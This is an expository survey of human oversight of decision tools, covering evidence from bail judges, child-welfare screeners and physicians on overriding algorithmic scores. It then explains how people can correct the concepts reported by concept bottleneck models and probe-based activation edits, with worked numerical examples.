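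Some of the low-skill judges' mistakes are easy to identify. They were less likely to release people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicts misconduct well, and more likely to release people with aggravating factors on their reports, which do predict it. They also overreacted to news. When an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate did not change. In a survey, low-skill judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and high-skill judges put more on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

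Cash bail may account for part of the gap. Low-skill judges set it about 10 percentage points more often, and the study counts defendants who cannot pay as detained. Detention under cash bail therefore depends partly on a defendant's money, which is a poor guide to risk. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. These may have prevented some misconduct, so high-skill judges may have chosen better conditions as well as better people to release.

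Very little of the useful information came from meeting the defendant. Judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes. Much of what the better judges knew was therefore already on paper, in fields that the algorithm did not use, and a better algorithm might have used some of it. Angelova and colleagues built a machine-learning model, but gave it only the original tool's inputs. It lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points on average and did better than 95% of judges.

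### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA adds up points for the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history, then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

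Imai (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions*, a talk about the same trial, reports that the judge overrode the tool's recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where the judge had seen it. When the judge had not seen the recommendation, the decision differed from it in 30.1% of cases, so the advice had some influence.

Seeing the advice did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues considered two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who was then arrested again, and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but its rate can be compared between the two halves of the trial, because random assignment should give each half the same share of people who would not be arrested again on a signature bond. If 50% of cases in one half end with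 a signature bond and no new arrest, and 52% do in the other, then needless cash bail must be 2 percentage points less common in the second half.

The tool never decided a case alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Even so, it would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge. If needless bail and a new arrest are equally bad, the data don't show whether the tool would have made more errors in total. The judge does better once needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new arrest. The researchers tried ratios from 1/100 to 100, and the tool was not clearly better at any of them.

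The researchers also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to make the bail decisions. Like the tool, it would have imposed more needless bail than the judge did.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new arrests, 45% got a signature bond when the tool's advice was available and 58% when it was not. The share of all defendants with a new arrest was 28% with the tool and 27% without it, a difference well within chance. The tool had no detectable effect on missed court dates or days in jail either. Danser and colleagues estimate that the type of bail changes the behavior of only about 5% of defendants, in which case even perfect advice would have prevented little crime.

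### Why the two bail studies disagree

The judges in the two places overrode recommendations at similar rates, so something else must explain the different results. Imai's counts show that the Wisconsin judge rejected 48% of the cash-bail recommendations they saw and 11% of the signature-bond recommendations. The corresponding figures in the mid-Atlantic city were 54% and 12%.

The most important difference between the tool and the judge is probably the tool's lower threshold for cash bail. The PSA recommended it in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in only 25%. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants, and 30% of the people selected for cash bail would be arrested again if released without it, whether the judge or the tool selects them. The judge imposes bail on 250 people, of whom 175 don't need it. The tool recommends it for 360, of whom 252 don't need it. The tool looks much worse on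 needless bail, although it is no worse at picking out risky people.

Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of differing release rates by holding the rate fixed. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept it because they wanted to know what would happen if a court followed the tool's actual recommendations. Both comparisons are sensible, but for different questions. A court that finds its tool too harsh can raise the threshold and keep the scores.

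Only one judge took part in the Wisconsin trial, as Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. That judge might have ranked among the best 10% in the mid-Atlantic city, and the trial can't show how other judges would have done. Raji and Liu also note that the judge saw the advice only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to be consistent may then ignore the advice altogether, so the trial could understate the effect of showing it in every case.

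The mid-Atlantic city probably had the better tool as well. It developed the score using its own defendants and updated it several times, and the score predicted nearly as well as a machine-learning model. Danser and colleagues suspect that the PSA classified risk poorly in Dane County. People with high scores there missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores, so overriding the score loses little accuracy.

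The choice of outcome explains less of the difference between the two studies. Angelova and colleagues combined missed court dates with new arrests, but got similar results for each separately. Ben-Michael and colleagues concentrated on new arrests, but found the tool harsher than the judge whichever outcome they used.

Studies from other courts and professions don't settle the disagreement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies of risk tools in criminal justice. Using a tool was associated with lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85), but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The analysis also measured the effect of having a tool, not the quality of individual overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations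 made worse hires, and a study of heart patients in which most departures from treatment guidelines had no measurable justification.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Statistical models use county records, such as a family's earlier contact with welfare services, to produce a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of the authorities removing a child from the home is high enough, the screen marks the case for mandatory investigation. A worker then needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

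The county later discovered that a software fault had been feeding the models wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real values. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. The fault let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) study errors that no one could ethically have introduced as an experiment. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they recalculated the scores and checked how workers had responded to the wrong ones.

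Workers investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked because of the fault. They did even better when the fault made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. When social workers visited the families, they offered services to more than half of the first group and 15% of the second.

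The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the tool. They had heard the phone call and could look up the correct records. If they relied on those, they would investigate high-risk families more often, whatever score the tool showed. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that people hired later might not do as well. Even these experienced workers followed the false mandatory mark more often than not, though some of those families may have needed a visit anyway.

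### Physicians and a false label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested physicians who had no independent records to check. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a drug. The screen showed labels, attributed to an AI, that classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. There was no AI, and the labels meant nothing, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered.

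Participants gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer for both groups was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%. The average ratings were 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, although the correct rating for both was zero.

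Following the labels also kept the physicians from seeing evidence against those labels. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. But this doesn't excuse the ratings in the second experiment, where the average physician left about 19 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover anyway.

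The task was much simpler than medical practice, where doctors know a patient's history and can check a label against it. The participants also did not know whether anyone had tested the AI, so it was reasonable for them to trust it at first. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions.

The hotline workers could act on independent evidence about each family without knowing that the tool was faulty. The physicians had no such evidence about any one patient, so they could find the fault only by noticing a pattern across dozens of outcomes. They were bad at this even though they saw each result immediately, which doctors in a real hospital rarely do. A hospital that wants to know whether its network misses collapsed lungs in patients without drains should therefore have someone count the errors instead of waiting for individual doctors to notice.

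Over-reliance also seems to depend on what else people can base their decisions on. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign so far that judges rely too much on risk scores. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time. Judges have case files and strong opinions of their own, whereas the physicians in the experiments faced a disease they had never heard of.

### From risk scores to trained networks

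None of the field studies above involved an end-to-end trained classifier.

| Study | People | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | 62 bail judges | Simple points score |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | One bail judge | Simple points score |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child-welfare hotline workers | Statistical models of county records |
| Vinas and colleagues | 223 physicians, in two experiments | No model, only false labels |

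Llama 3 is a neural network, but nobody trained it to predict who would be arrested again, and the judge never saw its answers.

The closest evidence is an experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists a neural network's predictions for chest X-rays. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary of the study's 2023 version, radiologists who saw the predictions were no more accurate on average unless they also had contextual information about the patient. This suggests that experts can gain little from a trained network too, at least when they have only the image and the prediction.

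People may be better at overriding image classifiers than bail scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that people can be expected to notice when an image classifier calls a dog a cat, but are less reliable at predicting which defendants will appear in court. The doctor with the emergency patient can see the edge of the collapsed lung, while a judge has to predict whether a defendant will be arrested.

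In another respect, the judge has the easier job. A points score has a short list of inputs, so a judge can check that it leaves out the defendant's mental illness and treat that as new information. A doctor cannot easily tell whether the network has already used the faint line at the lung's edge.

### Who takes the blame

People may also follow or override a tool to protect themselves. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime.

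*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that elections also affect compliance: judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct barely changed, so these judges were complying more without predicting better.

A low override rate is therefore weak evidence that people agree with a tool. Doctors might feel the same pressure if they expect a court to ask why they ignored a warning that proved correct. They would then order scans they considered unnecessary, and the hospital's records would show that they seldom overrode the network.

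### Required oversight and flawed tools

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can legitimize flawed tools. An agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. But if that person can't reliably detect the tool's errors, the requirement reassures people without protecting them much. It also shifts the blame for a bad decision from the people who bought and built the tool to the worker who failed to correct it.

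The results for bail judges and physicians support the first part of this argument. Most of the judges made things worse when they overrode the algorithm, and the physicians rarely used the evidence they had. A government that approves a tool because judges or doctors can override it is relying on a skill that many of them may not have.

The hotline workers are the best evidence that people can catch a tool's errors. They avoided many of the mistakes that full automation would have made by acting on every wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that tools should leave people free to contradict them and make it easier to spot mistakes. But besides the formal right to override, the workers in that county had access to the original records, time to read them and experience of deciding without the tool. Green's criticism applies most strongly where an agency grants the right to override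 without providing any of these.

Angelova and colleagues argue that no single oversight policy suits every judge, because the best judges improve on the algorithm and most do not. They suggest learning from the most skilled judges and constraining the least skilled. This would be hard to do judge by judge, because even with about 600 decisions per judge, their estimates were too imprecise to show reliably who was better than the algorithm. A court would find it easier to restrict the grounds for an override, for example by disallowing an out-of-state address as a reason to detain someone the tool would release.

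## Correcting the concepts a model reports

A bail judge who knew about a defendant's mental illness could reject the risk-scoring tool's recommendation, but could not enter the illness and see what the tool would then recommend. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) allows this kind of partial correction if the fact is one of the concepts the model uses.

### From image to concepts to label

Koh and colleagues build the model from two parts. An encoder g turns the input x into a list of concept values, ĉ = g(x), and a predictor f computes the answer from those values alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). When a person corrects one or more concepts, the corrected values replace the encoder's, the other concepts stay the same, and f runs again.

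Suppose the hospital's X-ray model uses two concepts. One is a visible lung edge, and the other is missing lung markings, meaning that no blood vessels show in the space outside the edge. The predictor computes the score

s = −1.4 + 1.5 × (lung edge) + 2 × (missing markings)

For the emergency patient, the encoder gives the lung edge a probability of 0.10 and missing markings a probability of 0.20, which produce the original score of −0.85. The lung edge has a weight of 1.5, so raising its value from 0.10 to 1 adds 1.35 to the score. The corrected score is 0.5, which gives the probability of 0.62. The doctor doesn't need to know the weight to make this correction.

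This arrangement requires someone to label the concepts in the training data. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays for which radiologists had already recorded ten findings, such as bone spurs, and a grade for the severity of arthritis. With such labels, engineers can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept.

They can train the two parts in three ways:

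- **Independent:** g learns to predict concepts from images, and f separately learns to predict labels from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from the concept values that g produces.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, minimizing the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. A larger λ keeps the concept values closer to the true concepts.

Of the three kinds of CBM, the jointly trained model gave the best uncorrected answers on a set of bird photographs. It named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential one. An end-to-end network did better, with an error rate of 17.5%. On the knee X-rays, all three kinds of CBM did at least as well as the end-to-end network.

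Independent training works best if people will make many corrections, because its predictor learns from true concept values, which are what corrections supply. A jointly trained predictor learns from the encoder's estimates, so a corrected value may be unlike anything it received in training. When Koh and colleagues set λ very low on the knee X-rays, replacing the concepts with their true values slightly increased the error. A hospital therefore needs to decide before training whether its doctors will correct concepts.

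The corrections in these tests came from the datasets' own labels, standing in for an expert who never makes a mistake.

### The bird photographs behind much of the evidence

The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, the standard dataset for research on CBMs. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, split about evenly between training and testing. Researchers usually keep 112 of its 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as "black wing" or "striped chest", and sort them into 28 groups, such as wing color.

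The original attribute labels contain many errors, so researchers usually replace them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wing", they all get it. This makes the species easier to predict, but a concept's "true" value may not match the photograph.

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of black terns, most of which have black underparts in the photographs, though a few have white ones. Someone who truthfully enters "white" for a white-bellied tern can push the model toward the wrong species, while the false entry "black" gives the right one.

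They also tested the common practice of setting an attribute to "absent" when the relevant part of the bird is out of sight. On photographs where the model already had every concept right, this raised the error more than sevenfold. So a doctor who can't see the lung's edge in a blurred image should leave that concept unchanged, and the software needs a "can't tell" option that keeps the model's value.

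### When a concept correction beats an override

Someone may see that a bird has a striped chest without knowing which of 200 species it is. They can correct the chest pattern the model reports, even though they can't override its species prediction. Koh and colleagues expect corrections to be most useful in cases like this, where people can identify the concepts more easily than the label.

Because a correction keeps the rest of the model's evidence, it can also lead to a different decision from an override. Suppose immediate treatment is worthwhile when the probability of a collapsed lung is above 0.8, and a CT scan is better below that. With the corrected probability of 0.62, the doctor would order a scan, whereas after an override to "collapsed lung" the doctor would treat immediately. If the doctor is certain only about the edge, the scan is the better choice.

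An override is better when the person knows the answer from something outside the concept list. If a CT scan has already shown the collapse, there is no concept to change and no reason to consult the model.

### Choosing which concept to check

A doctor can check two concepts in a few seconds, but checking 112 for every photograph would take too long, so Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which concepts to check first.

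The simplest good rule is to check the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. Halving the species error on CUB took 12 corrections chosen this way and 43 chosen at random. Another rule estimates how much checking a concept would change the answer. The computer runs the predictor once with the concept absent, which gives the answer ŷ₀, and once with it present, which gives ŷ₁. If the encoder gives the concept a probability of ĉ, its priority is

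(1 − ĉ) × D(ŷ₀, ŷ) + ĉ × D(ŷ₁, ŷ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. This rule did best on SkinCon, a collection of skin-disease images, though its lead over random choice was smaller there.

For the emergency patient, the doctor would check the missing markings first under both rules. Their probability of 0.20 is closer to 0.5 than the edge's 0.10, and their priority under the second rule is 0.073, compared with 0.024 for the edge. But the encoder's error is larger for the edge. Both rules rely on the model's probabilities, so they tend to rank its confident mistakes low. Shin and colleagues got excellent results by correcting the concepts with the largest actual errors first, but this requires knowing the concepts' true values in advance. A doctor who has already spotted a wrong concept should correct it, wherever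 the rule ranks it.

The second rule needs more computation. With k concepts, it runs the predictor about 2k + 2 times, or 226 times for the 112 concepts in CUB. The predictor is usually tiny, so these runs cost far less than an expert's time. Shin and colleagues also found that sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images works better than giving every image the same number, because some images need none.

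The best rule for choosing which concept to correct depends on the model. On CUB, a rule that picked the concept expected to make the answer most certain did worse than random choice when the model was trained sequentially or jointly.

### Letting one correction update the others

A visible lung edge makes missing markings more likely, but in the example the doctor's correction left the missing-markings concept at 0.20. A standard CBM updates only the concepts a person corrects, so the person has to correct related concepts one by one.

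Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a small network that revises the remaining concepts after each correction. They train it to predict those concepts accurately by simulating corrections on labelled examples. It never changes a value the person entered. The revised values go to both the predictor and the rule that chooses the next concept to check, which avoids asking about a concept that the last correction has nearly determined.

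On CUB, each step corrected a whole group of attributes. The model reached 93.9% accuracy after about 16 of the 28 steps with this addition and about 24 without it. The gain was small on a set of celebrity portraits with only eight concepts, where accuracy stayed below 38% even after correcting all of them.

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) builds the relationships into the model itself. Each concept has a logit, which is the score that becomes its probability, and the model learns a multivariate normal distribution over all the logits. If a correction moves the logit of concept i by some amount, the expected logit of concept j moves by

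(Σᵢⱼ / Σᵢᵢ) × that amount

where Σᵢⱼ is the covariance of the two logits and Σᵢᵢ is the variance of the first. Suppose that setting the lung edge to "present" raises its logit by 4.5, and that the ratio is 0.5. The logit for missing markings then rises by 2.25, which takes its probability from 0.20 to 0.70. With these values, the predictor's score is 1.5 instead of 0.5, and the probability of a collapsed lung is 0.82 instead of 0.62.

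The doctor has only said "present", however, so the computer has to choose a logit to represent that answer. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticizes the stochastic version for updating the other concepts from this chosen number rather than from the doctor's answer. The paper's alternative sorts cases into hidden classes, each with its own probability for every concept. Suppose 10% of patients belong to a class in which 80% have a visible edge and 90% have missing markings, while in the other class the figures are 2% and 10%. Once the doctor reports a visible edge, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first class from 10% to 82% and the probability of missing markings from 18% to 75%.

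These methods save work when a case is typical, but they also spread mistakes. If the doctor has mistaken a skin fold for the lung's edge, a standard CBM gets one wrong concept, while a model that updates related concepts may get several.

### Do people correct the right concepts?

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The concepts were features such as "time pressure" and "reply request", whose presence is partly a matter of opinion. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The concepts were visible features such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Each model used six concepts.

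The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of support. Everyone classified ten items and received no feedback on their answers. In the three groups with a model, the model classified eight of the ten items correctly.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

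On the emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, but the differences among the three could be due to chance. On the sparrows, both kinds of support with concepts helped, but the label alone did not clearly help. Being able to change the concepts helped almost no more than just seeing them. The model alone was right 80% of the time, so even the best-supported people were only about three percentage points more accurate than the model.

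Seeing the concepts did help people judge emails correctly when the model was wrong. Those who saw its label and concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

The participants who could change concepts usually left them alone:

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |
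| People who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |
| Accuracy on items where they changed a concept | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items where they did not | 83% | 79% |

Participants were clearly more likely to change a wrong concept than a right one, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. Because most concepts are right to begin with, even a low rate of mistaken changes can introduce many errors. Suppose a participant sees 60 concepts, 10 of them wrong. At the rates for emails, the participant would correct about two wrong concepts and make four or five right ones wrong. At the rates for sparrows, they would correct about three and make two or three wrong. This may be why changing concepts was associated with better answers for sparrows but not for emails.

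When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never changed a concept, accuracy in the interactive sparrow group rose from 83% to 86%. That was higher than with the label alone, but barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Leaving these people out undoes the random assignment, since those who used the controls may have been more motivated and might have done better with any kind of support. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole gain, because leaving out the same kind of people in the email experiment produced no similar improvement. This is weak evidence, since extra effort may help more when the answer is visible in a photograph than when it depends on judging an email's tone.

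Using the controls may also have lowered people's opinion of the model. In both experiments, participants who changed concepts gave it lower ratings than the label-only group did on whether it could outperform a novice. Overall trust did not clearly differ between the groups.

### Better concepts without better answers

Two earlier experiments also found little benefit from corrections. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model reported 22 concepts and was right on seven of the ten images. Seven participants made a total of 93 changes to the concepts and were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who made none.

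The changes generally kept the concepts as accurate as before or made them more accurate, but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the doctors gave weight to different concepts. But some of the changes were not meant as corrections. The researchers classed 45 of the 93 as adjustments, in which people moved a slider partway or changed the same concept repeatedly, often to see how the model would respond.

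The doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time on images where they made changes and 82% of the time on the others. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that using the controls helped people trust the model about as much as its 70% accuracy warranted. The doctors may instead have used the controls when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

In their other experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from one of two models. The better model recommended the right move 98.9% of the time in testing, and the worse one 81.3%. Players' corrections maintained or improved the worse model's advice but degraded the better model's. Players who saw the concepts chose better moves than those who saw only the recommendation, but players who changed concepts did not do clearly better than those who didn't.

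Both experiments were small, and Bogani and colleagues point out other weaknesses. The blackjack groups had 13 people each, and the sliders let people enter confusing in-between values for facts that are either true or false. The dermatology experiment had no group working without the model, so it can't show whether the model helped the doctors. Still, a doctor can correct a finding and get the same wrong diagnosis. Doctors typically changed only two or three of an image's 22 concepts, so the rest may have outweighed the correction.

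### Automatic corrections on thousands of images

Researchers can test far more corrections by automating them. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a CBM that compares the concepts in an image with those linked to each possible label and chooses the closest match. They used an object detector's labels to decide which concepts were present in each CUB test photograph, then raised the model's values for those concepts by a fixed amount.

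The best setting corrected 60.67% of the model's errors and turned 9.92% of its right answers into wrong ones, raising accuracy from 76.46% to 83.16%. The second percentage applies to many more photographs because the model had been right about three quarters of the time. The edits corrected about 827 wrong answers and made about 439 right ones wrong.

Doubling the strength of the edit removed most of the net gain, and the two most drastic edits broke more answers than they fixed:

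| Edit on CUB | Errors fixed | Right answers broken | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild increase | 60.67% | 9.92% | +388 |
| Twice as strong | 61.12% | 17.82% | +44 |
| Four times as strong | 59.43% | 24.46% | −273 |
| Replace all values with the detector's labels | 54.44% | 40.07% | −1,032 |

Replacing every value did so badly partly because the detector misses concepts, and the edit marked every missed concept as absent. The edit also erased the differences between strong and weak evidence.

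When Shi and colleagues shuffled the concept labels, so that the same number of increases went to the wrong concepts, accuracy fell to 53.54%. This shows that the meaning of the concepts mattered, but not that a person could achieve the same gain. For training photographs, the detector searched only for concepts associated with the bird's true species. If it did the same for the test photographs, the edits revealed information about the correct species.

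*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that classifies an image from a written caption. To test corrections, the researchers added the top-ranked concept of the true class to each caption. On the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Someone who didn't already know the true class could not choose that concept as reliably.

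### Learning when to ask the expert

The methods above either assume the person is right or let them decide when to step in. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model to predict when a particular expert is likely to do better than it would. For each concept, and for the final label, the model can output its own value or defer, using the expert's answer instead.

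The training goal counts one point for every wrong answer, whether the model or the expert gave it, and adds a cost λ each time the model defers. Deferring is therefore worthwhile when

P(expert wrong) + λ < P(model wrong)

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about the lung's edge on a certain kind of image, and the radiologist has a 10% chance. The model should defer if λ, the penalty for asking, is below 0.20. If the radiologist is wrong 35% of the time on such images, the model should keep its own answer even when λ is zero. The model can therefore rely on a doctor for one finding and not for another, which it couldn't do if it used only the doctor's overall accuracy.

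The computer can't minimize this count directly, so it minimizes a substitute that treats "defer" as an extra category and rewards the model for choosing it on training cases where the expert was right. Pugnana and colleagues prove that minimizing the substitute also minimizes the original count, provided the parts of the model train independently and share no adjustable weights. The method needs a record of the expert's answers on the training cases, much as a hospital would need a log of first opinions to judge overrides.

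The test of the deferring CBM used 10,000 small photographs of objects and animals, with labels from real people. The 16 concepts could not distinguish some classes, such as cats and deer, so correcting the concepts could not have settled those cases. With no penalty for deferring, the system was 98.4% accurate, and the model supplied about 82% of the final labels. An end-to-end network that could defer only the final label reached 94.7%. When λ was 0.5, the deferring CBM's accuracy fell to 82.9%, below the end-to-end network's 87.8%.

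On CUB, the simulated experts always knew the species but made mistakes about the concepts, at rates based on how unsure the original annotators had been. With these experts, letting the model defer on both concepts and species had no clear advantage over letting it defer on species alone. For one photograph of a sparrow, the model deferred on five of the 112 concepts, including features partly hidden by grass. The simulated expert got some of the five wrong, but the final species prediction was correct. Without help, the model would have got it wrong.

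Asking people to check five named concepts might also help the third of Bogani and colleagues' participants who never changed a concept. Pugnana and colleagues didn't test this, because no live users worked with their system. Their method assumes a single expert. If several radiologists share the work, a model trained on one radiologist's record could defer to a colleague on findings that the colleague reads badly. The method also treats checking a concept as the same amount of work as giving a final label, although a doctor can usually check one finding faster than make a whole diagnosis.

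## Correcting a network that has no concept layer

The hospital's original network outputs no concepts, and rebuilding it as a CBM would usually mean labelling concepts across the whole training set. Engineers can often train a probe to predict "visible lung edge" from the network's activations instead. But Koh and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that even when a probe predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to modify the activations so that only this concept changes. Laguna and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 and measured how often it improves the network's answer.

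### From a finding to new activations

The method needs a finished network and a fairly small set of images with concept labels. It has three steps:

1. Run the labelled images through the first part of the network, h, and train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activations z. The network's own weights stay the same.
2. Take the concept values c′ that the doctor believes are true for a new image, and search for the activations z′ that minimize λ × L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′).
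3. Run the rest of the network on the new activations, which gives the corrected answer g(z′).

In the second step, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the doctor's values, and d is the distance between the new and original activations. The search starts at z and takes small steps that reduce the total, much as training does. A larger λ brings the probe's reading closer to the doctor's values but moves the activations further. The search takes seconds on a graphics processor.

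In one of Laguna and colleagues' examples, a network classified a photograph of a grizzly bear as an otter, and correcting a few concepts changed the answer to grizzly bear. In another, the network correctly classified a grizzly bear, but entering different concept values changed the answer to polar bear, because the method follows the concept values the user enters whether or not they are true.

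*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on neural networks' internal workings, notes that a probe may be inaccurate because the activations lack the information or because the probe is too simple to extract it. Laguna and colleagues mostly used linear probes, but on animal photographs, corrections helped more with a non-linear one.

### The smallest edit, worked out

With a linear probe, a few lines of algebra show what an edit does. Suppose the probe computes the concept score w·z + b, where w·z means multiplying the matching entries of w and z and adding up the products. The doctor wants the score to equal t. Moving z at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged and only adds distance, so the smallest edit moves along w itself, to z′ = z + kw for some number k. The new score is w·z + k‖w‖² + b, where ‖w‖² is w·w. Setting this equal to t and solving for k gives

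z′ = z + (t − w·z − b) w / ‖w‖²

If the network's output is a score v·z, the edit changes it by

(t − w·z − b) (v·w) / ‖w‖²

The first factor is the size of the doctor's correction. The second, the product v·w, depends on how closely the output's weights align with the probe's. If they are at right angles, v·w is zero and no correction changes the answer, however accurate the probe is.

Suppose the activations are two numbers, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0.1, 1). Raising the concept score by 2 adds (2, 0) to the activations but raises the output score by only 0.2. The emergency patient's output score would go from −0.85 to −0.65, and the probability of a collapsed lung from 0.30 to 0.34. The same finding raised the output score by 1.35 in the CBM. To match that here, the concept score would have to rise by 13.5.

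The same network might also compute a pneumonia score, using the weights (1, 0). The correction moves that score by the full 2, which would raise the probability of pneumonia from 0.12 to 0.50. The doctor corrected a finding about a collapsed lung, but this barely changed that diagnosis and greatly changed the one for pneumonia. Anyone checking only the collapsed-lung output would miss this.

In practice the search stops short of t because it also penalizes distance from the original activations. If L is the squared error and d the squared distance, the edit closes a fraction λ‖w‖² / (1 + λ‖w‖²) of the gap. With λ = 0.8 and ‖w‖ = 1, it closes 44%, so the concept score rises by 0.89 instead of 2, and both outputs move proportionally less.

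### When the probe points the wrong way

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) showed for image classifiers that the best direction for reading a concept from the activations can differ from the direction in which the concept changes them. So we can't conclude from the 0.2 that the network makes little use of the lung's edge.

Suppose each unit of "visible lung edge" adds (1, 1) to the activations, and each unit of image brightness adds (0, 1). The best linear probe for the lung edge is w = (1, 0), because the first number depends only on the edge. If the edge were 2 units more visible, the activations would change by (2, 2). The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 2 adds only (2, 0), which is the change you would see if the edge were 2 units more visible and the image 2 units darker.

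| Output weights | Change if the edge were really more visible | Change from the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1) | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |

The edit hardly changes an output with the weights (0.1, 1), even though that output relies heavily on the lung's edge. It greatly changes an output with the weights (1, −1), which depends only on brightness. So the effect of a probe-based edit can understate or overstate how much the network relies on a concept.

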